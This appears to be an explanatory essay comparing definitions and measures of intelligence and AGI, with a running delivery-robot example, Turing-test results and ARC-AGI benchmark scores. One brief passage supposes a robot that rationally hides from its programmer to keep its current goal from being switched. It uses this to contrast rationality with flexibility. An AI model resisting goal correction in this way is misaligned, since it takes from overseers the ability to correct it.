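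Legg and Hutter could reply that each turn may stand for one tick of a clock, with "still thinking" as a possible action, so that the slow robot would lose reward while it computed. This reply works for a physical robot, whose behaviour someone can time, but it makes no difference to AIXI, a mathematical function that takes no time to produce an action. Resource limits are therefore not superfluous, because leaving them out ranks an agent that cannot exist above all others.

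AIXI is unrealistic in a related way. Genewein and colleagues explain that it cannot model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. A real robot's planning drains the same battery as its wheels, so the robot should take the energy used for planning into account.

Whether the objection to resource limits holds depends on how a definition uses the limits. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel asked for appropriate choices "given" an agent's limits, which most naturally means that one should not expect more of an agent than its senses and processor allow. An agent with an enormously powerful processor can meet that condition if it uses the processor well. The condition excludes a machine without limits only if "given" means that an agent must have them.

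The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but it assumes that the rat is as fast as a human. If the rat needed a year for every problem that a person solves in a minute, few people would say that it had human-level intelligence. People's judgments of intelligence therefore seem to depend on speed, though not on brain size.

Legg and Hutter come close to accepting this. They write that an agent might eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which wouldn't take much intelligence. To them, intelligence seems to involve learning "as quickly as possible given the constraints imposed by the problem". Their formula rewards quick learning, but it measures speed in turns, so it accounts for how much data an agent needs but not how much it computes. They call computational efficiency a key goal of AI research but leave it out of their definition.

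### Definitions and measures that include the limits

Wang (2019) makes resource limits more central than Poole, Mackworth and Goebel did, defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficient resources are a stricter condition than finite ones, since a computer with finite memory can still store a table of the best move for every position in noughts and crosses. Under Wang's definition, it can play perfectly from that table without showing any intelligence.

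Wang's definition is more open to the objection that it is wrong. If engineers gave a system enough knowledge and computing power for all its tasks, it would perform better but no longer count as intelligent. Wang could answer that no finite system has enough of either for an open-ended world. But then every agent lacks resources, and Legg and Hutter can again ask why the definition needs to mention this limit.

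William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, raised a different objection in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, his 2020 reply to Wang. He complains that Wang set out to define AI but defined only intelligence, and adds that Wang's definition is really a theory of intelligence. He proposes defining AI as computational cognition. In *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he quotes Wang's remark that the "A" in AI is "not a big issue" and that the trouble comes mostly from the "I".

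The distinction between a definition and a theory bears on resource limits, though Wang's neglect of the "A" does not. Every intelligent system may have to cope with too little time and knowledge, and this may even explain why intelligence exists. People could accept both claims as discoveries about intelligent systems without making them part of the meaning of "intelligence".

Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), praised Wang's definition but wanted success at tasks to count for slightly more. They pointed out that people use the word "intelligence" this way for animals and human experts. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at once seems intelligent even if she already has all the knowledge she needs.

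Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had precisely defined good choices under limits in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The delivery robot's bounded-optimal program therefore depends on its computer. If the two planners are the only choices, the quick one is bounded-optimal on the slow computer and the careful one on the fast computer. Russell and Subramanian argued that bounded optimality is desirable in practice and that people can construct programs that provably achieve it. They also suggested that it could characterise AI as a field, but were less sure that this claim would last.

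Bounded optimality avoids the problem with the rat because it doesn't compare agents with different brains, but for the same reason it can't measure how intelligent an agent is. Even a thermostat is bounded-optimal if it runs the best possible program for its tiny chip. Bounded optimality clarifies the fourth condition in the 1998 definition but can't replace the other three.

Hutter also designed a bounded agent, AIXI<sup>tl</sup>, which considers only programs up to a certain length and limits the time they may take on each turn. These limits apply to the agent, however, and do not change the formula for universal intelligence.

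For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with computer scientist Leonid Levin's Kt measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Doubling the running time therefore counts as much as making the program one bit longer. The formula would then give less weight to environments that take long to compute, but it still would not penalize an agent for being slow.

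Other researchers have tried to account for the time or computation an agent uses. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), designed a test that runs in physical time, so the environment does not wait for the agent to act. An examiner can stop the test at any moment and get an approximate score. Ben Goertzel, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), proposed a measure that divides an agent's performance by the computing resources it uses, under which the rat could score higher than a human. He also defined a measure without the division, so he can say that the two are equally capable and that the rat is more efficient.

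*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) extends Legg and Hutter's formula to include energy and hardware. The same algorithm may run more slowly on an unsuitable chip and achieve less in a given time. Measured intelligence is then a property of the algorithm and hardware together, as it is for a robot that has to deliver coffee using its own processor.

A single ratio doesn't show that one agent may do better with little computation and another with a lot. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, therefore compares agents at every budget. He calls the performance that a system can reach at each level of work its "grasp". One system clearly has the better grasp if it performs at least as well as the other at every level of work. Neither of the robot's planners meets this standard, because the quick one is better on any budget under 10 minutes and the careful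 one finds the better plan on a larger budget.

Sunehag also holds constant the amount of extra information each system receives, because a hint can save a lot of work. Suppose a program searches for a 20-bit code by trying every possibility in order, and the right one comes last. It needs 1,048,576 attempts, but only 1,024 if someone tells it the first ten bits.

Sunehag uses "grind" for success that takes a lot of work. As an example, he cites OpenAI's report in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Under universal intelligence, the proof would earn the same credit however much computation it took. In Sunehag's terms, a system that found the proof with a tenth of the work would have a better grasp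 of the problem.

Legg and Hutter have since co-authored, with Genewein and colleagues, a description of superintelligence that mentions speed. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would do the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The description is informal and covers one very high level of intelligence, and the formula behind it still has no term for the agent's computing time.

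## Rival definitions and where they disagree

Legg and Hutter disagree with Poole, Mackworth and Goebel about resource limits, but both groups judge an agent by how well it pursues its goals, whether it is a person, a machine or an ant colony. Other definitions drop at least one of these shared assumptions.

### Human likeness

In 1950 Turing proposed the typed-conversation test that Block's machine would pass. As Poole and Mackworth put it in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, if an interrogator can't tell the unseen witness from a human being, the witness must be intelligent. Failing the test doesn't prove a lack of intelligence, since a dog would fail simply because it can't type.

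The best argument for the Turing test is that a conversation can turn to any subject. In Turing's example, the interrogator suggests putting "a winter's day" into a Shakespeare sonnet, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. To answer like this, a machine would have to draw on knowledge of poetry, flattery and holidays, and pick out what is relevant at each point. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel share Turing's premise that behaviour defines intelligence, but they judge an agent's behaviour by its own goal, whereas Turing compares a machine's behaviour with a person's.

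Poole and Mackworth complain that the Turing test may recognise intelligence but provides no way to realise it. The same is true of their own definition, since nobody can build a robot from the words "appropriate" and "flexible". But its four conditions divide the problem into parts. An engineer whose robot keeps falling downstairs can check whether it misjudges the risk, has the wrong goal or fails to learn, whereas a failed Turing test gives much less indication of what to fix.

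The computer scientist Hector Levesque suggested a narrower kind of question, which Poole and Mackworth also discuss. In one example, councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. "They" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second, and no simple statistical method gives the answer. Poole and Mackworth put similar questions to the 2022 version of ChatGPT, including a nonsensical one about a doorway that won't fit through a chair. ChatGPT didn't point out that the question made no sense, and suggested that the chair's armrests might be in the way.

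Language models have since passed Turing's test, at least in short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they did so 36% of the time.

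Those two figures are also the strongest evidence against the test, because GPT-4.5 had the same abilities both times and was only better disguised as a human in one of them. A machine can also fail by doing something better than a human could, such as multiplying two long numbers instantly. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) concluded that the traditional test can't reliably detect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities, usually specified by comparison with human ones. He proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" instead.

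### Best action

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* sorts eight definitions of AI into a table by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether their standard is people or an ideal, which the book calls rationality. The Turing test belongs under "acting humanly". The table quotes Poole, Mackworth and Goebel under "acting rationally": "Computational Intelligence is the study of the design of intelligent agents."

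That sentence mentions neither action nor rationality, so the classification makes sense only to a reader who knows the four conditions. The classification is fair, but "appropriate" is a weaker word than "rational". *A.I. go by many names* (Dahlke, 2024) quotes Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, "the best expected outcome". If the delivery robot knows a second safe route that takes four and a half minutes and scores 91 points, but takes the five-minute route and scores 90, it has not acted rationally in the strict sense, though few people would call its action inappropriate.

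The 1998 definition is stricter than rationality in requiring an agent to learn. A robot whose designer correctly measured the risk of a fall can be rational without learning anything, but it does not meet the 1998 definition. In an unfamiliar building, a rational robot usually does learn, because what it finds out on early trips improves later ones.

Flexibility about goals doesn't follow in the same way. Suppose the robot cares only about coffee and somebody wants to switch it to parcels. Under the robot's current goal, trips after the switch would score zero instead of 90 points, so the rational choice is to prevent the switch if it can. A robot that hides from its programmer for this reason may be perfectly rational, but it isn't flexible to changing goals.

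The best argument for rationality as a standard is that it has an exact mathematical definition, from which engineers can derive designs that provably meet it. Human behaviour, by contrast, suits one particular environment and includes many mistakes. Like Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, Russell and Norvig appeal to the history of flight, noting that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that a pigeon would mistake for another pigeon.

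Russell and Norvig themselves raise the strongest objection to their own definition, which is that always doing the right thing takes too much computation in a complicated environment, so no real agent is perfectly rational. They treat perfect rationality as a good starting point for analysis and deal with limited rationality separately, whereas Poole, Mackworth and Goebel include the limits in their definition.

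Dahlke has the opposite worry, that definitions of this kind, including the 1998 book's, let in too much. His example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. A regression program takes in data, minimises its errors and improves as more data arrive, so it formally qualifies. Dahlke would exclude it if its goal were to develop its own model of the world, but then whether it qualifies depends on how somebody describes the goal. The 1998 definition excludes the program more simply, because the program can't take on a different goal.

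### The computational part of success

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Legg and Hutter reprinted his definition in their collection.

McCarthy's definition separates intelligence from physical strength. Suppose two delivery robots run the same program, but one has a weaker motor, so it takes 10 minutes on the safe route instead of 5 and scores 80 points a trip instead of 90. By McCarthy's definition they are equally intelligent, because they differ only in a part that does no computing. The word "ability" also excludes luck. A robot that risks the stairs and happens not to fall has no more ability than one that takes the same risk and falls.

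This matches how people usually judge each other. An illness that weakens a physicist's muscles makes it harder for her to achieve her goals but does not make her less intelligent. The 1998 definition can lead to the same conclusion if a weak motor counts as one of the robot's circumstances. The slow robot then acts appropriately as long as it plans for its slowness.

But it is often hard to say where the computational part ends, a question that a purely behavioural definition avoids. A walking robot with well-designed springs in its legs may keep its balance without calculating anything, while another needs a fast processor. If they walk equally well, the second seems to count as more intelligent under McCarthy's definition because it does the same thing more laboriously. The ant colony raises a similar problem, because its scent trail combines the reports of many ants, and this could be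 considered computation by the colony or just chemistry.

### Speed of learning

The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", in another definition from Legg and Hutter's collection. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, turned a similar idea into a measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it has had. In simplified form, the credit for learning one task is

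difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the task goes beyond what the system could copy from its practice. The full formula also weights the skill the system reaches and averages over many tasks.

Suppose two robots learn to deliver coffee in a new building and become equally good at it. The difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first starts with a detailed map and gets long training, so its prior knowledge is 0.8 and its experience is 0.4. The second starts with little more than the idea of walls and doors and gets a few trips, so its prior knowledge is 0.1 and its experience is 0.2.

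First robot: 0.6 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.5

Second robot: 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2

The second is four times as intelligent on this task, although nobody watching the deliveries could tell them apart. A system can have high skill but low intelligence because a designer can produce skill through built-in knowledge or practice. Block's table of stored answers is the extreme case, since the programmers supplied everything it can do. The 1998 definition requires learning but does not set a speed for it, and it also counts the resulting action.

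Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply the idea. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects and counting, so that extra knowledge gives little advantage. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and the best scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later.

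ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of moves a system makes with the number made by people playing for the first time. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

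OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its long history. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, it solved all six levels. The model's earlier result, in July, had puzzled OpenAI and looked like a clear case of high skill with poor learning, because the model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, yet did badly at simple games.

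The same gap appears in later models. The standard set-up preserves only the notes a model writes, whereas the alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves its reasoning. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal.

| Model | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
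| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard set-up in December with 81.2%. The column that measures the model's intelligence depends on what counts as the agent, as with the ant trail and the language model's saved notes. If stored reasoning is part of the agent, the best agents now learn these games as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

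The scores leave out the cost of computation. The foundation plots it separately in its *Leaderboard*, on the grounds that intelligence includes using minimal resources. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and cost about $48,000 to test. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, because it did more reasoning per move and needed far fewer moves.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows how to calculate the denominator of Chollet's formula for a model trained on a large part of the internet. ARC-AGI keeps its test puzzles private, but it can't subtract what a model learned from similar puzzles, or what a contest team built in because it knew the format. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at new puzzles of this kind, but weaker evidence of efficient learning in general. Chollet's measure also gives an expert no credit for what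 she already knows, a drawback Crosby and Shevlin saw in Wang's definition.

### Human range

The 1998 definition sets no threshold, whereas definitions of AGI usually set one at some human level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and note that Legg, one of their co-authors, coined it independently in 2001.

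*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 3 out of 10 for speed and 0 for storing long-term memories. Storing long-term memories includes continually learning new information, so it is close to the 1998 condition of learning from experience.

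A total score can hide the complete lack of one ability. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, although by tomorrow it would have forgotten everything it learned today. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain and compares ways of averaging that penalise low scores more or less heavily. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, both this system and GPT-5 would score zero. The choice of average doesn't affect which systems pass, because only full marks in every ability give 100%.

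Burnell and colleagues propose a different list of ten faculties and a direct comparison between AI and people. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the AI, under the same conditions. They describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample. The standard is stricter than that, because if the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. The faculties are correlated in people, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fail. Burnell and colleagues measure response speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware.

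Legg instead sets the threshold for "minimal AGI" by tasks. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other levels, from AI that does most jobs as well as a typical human to AI that matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

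The best argument for such thresholds is that people can check them. Without one, two observers can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about what to call it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system with a serious gap in its abilities is not AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. But it also finds that definition unclear on whether good answers to prompts are enough, whereas the 1998 definition requires an agent to act.

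The strongest objection is that a list of human abilities may be the wrong standard for a machine. Burnell and colleagues concede that some of these abilities may not matter for artificial systems, which may also have abilities that people lack. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 working with Claude, and it would be strange if poor hearing kept a system with such abilities below the threshold. Most of these researchers could reply that they are defining a level of AI, not intelligence as such. In that case they disagree with Poole, Mackworth and Goebel less than they seem to, and a dog can be intelligent without coming near the human range.

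### Verdicts on four cases

The definitions below don't all define quite the same thing. Russell and Norvig give a standard for whether a system acts rationally, and Hendrycks and colleagues give one for whether it is an AGI.

| Definition | Thermostat | Ant colony | Table of stored answers | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poole, Mackworth and Goebel | No, it doesn't learn | Disputed: its memory is a trail on the ground | Yes in principle, but no real machine could hold it | Yes, unless learning has to change the weights |
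| Turing test | No verdict, it can't converse | No verdict, it can't converse | Yes, its replies are sensible | Yes, in five-minute conversations |
| Russell and Norvig | Yes, if its sensor allows nothing better | Disputed: its foraging may not be the best possible | Only if every stored reply is the best one | On some tasks |
| Chollet | No, it acquires no skill | A little: it learns routes to new food | No, the programmers supplied the skill | Yes on ARC-AGI-3, but the score leaves out its training |
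| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No, it has no language or mathematics | No, it can't see or hear | Not GPT-5, which scored 0 for storing memories |
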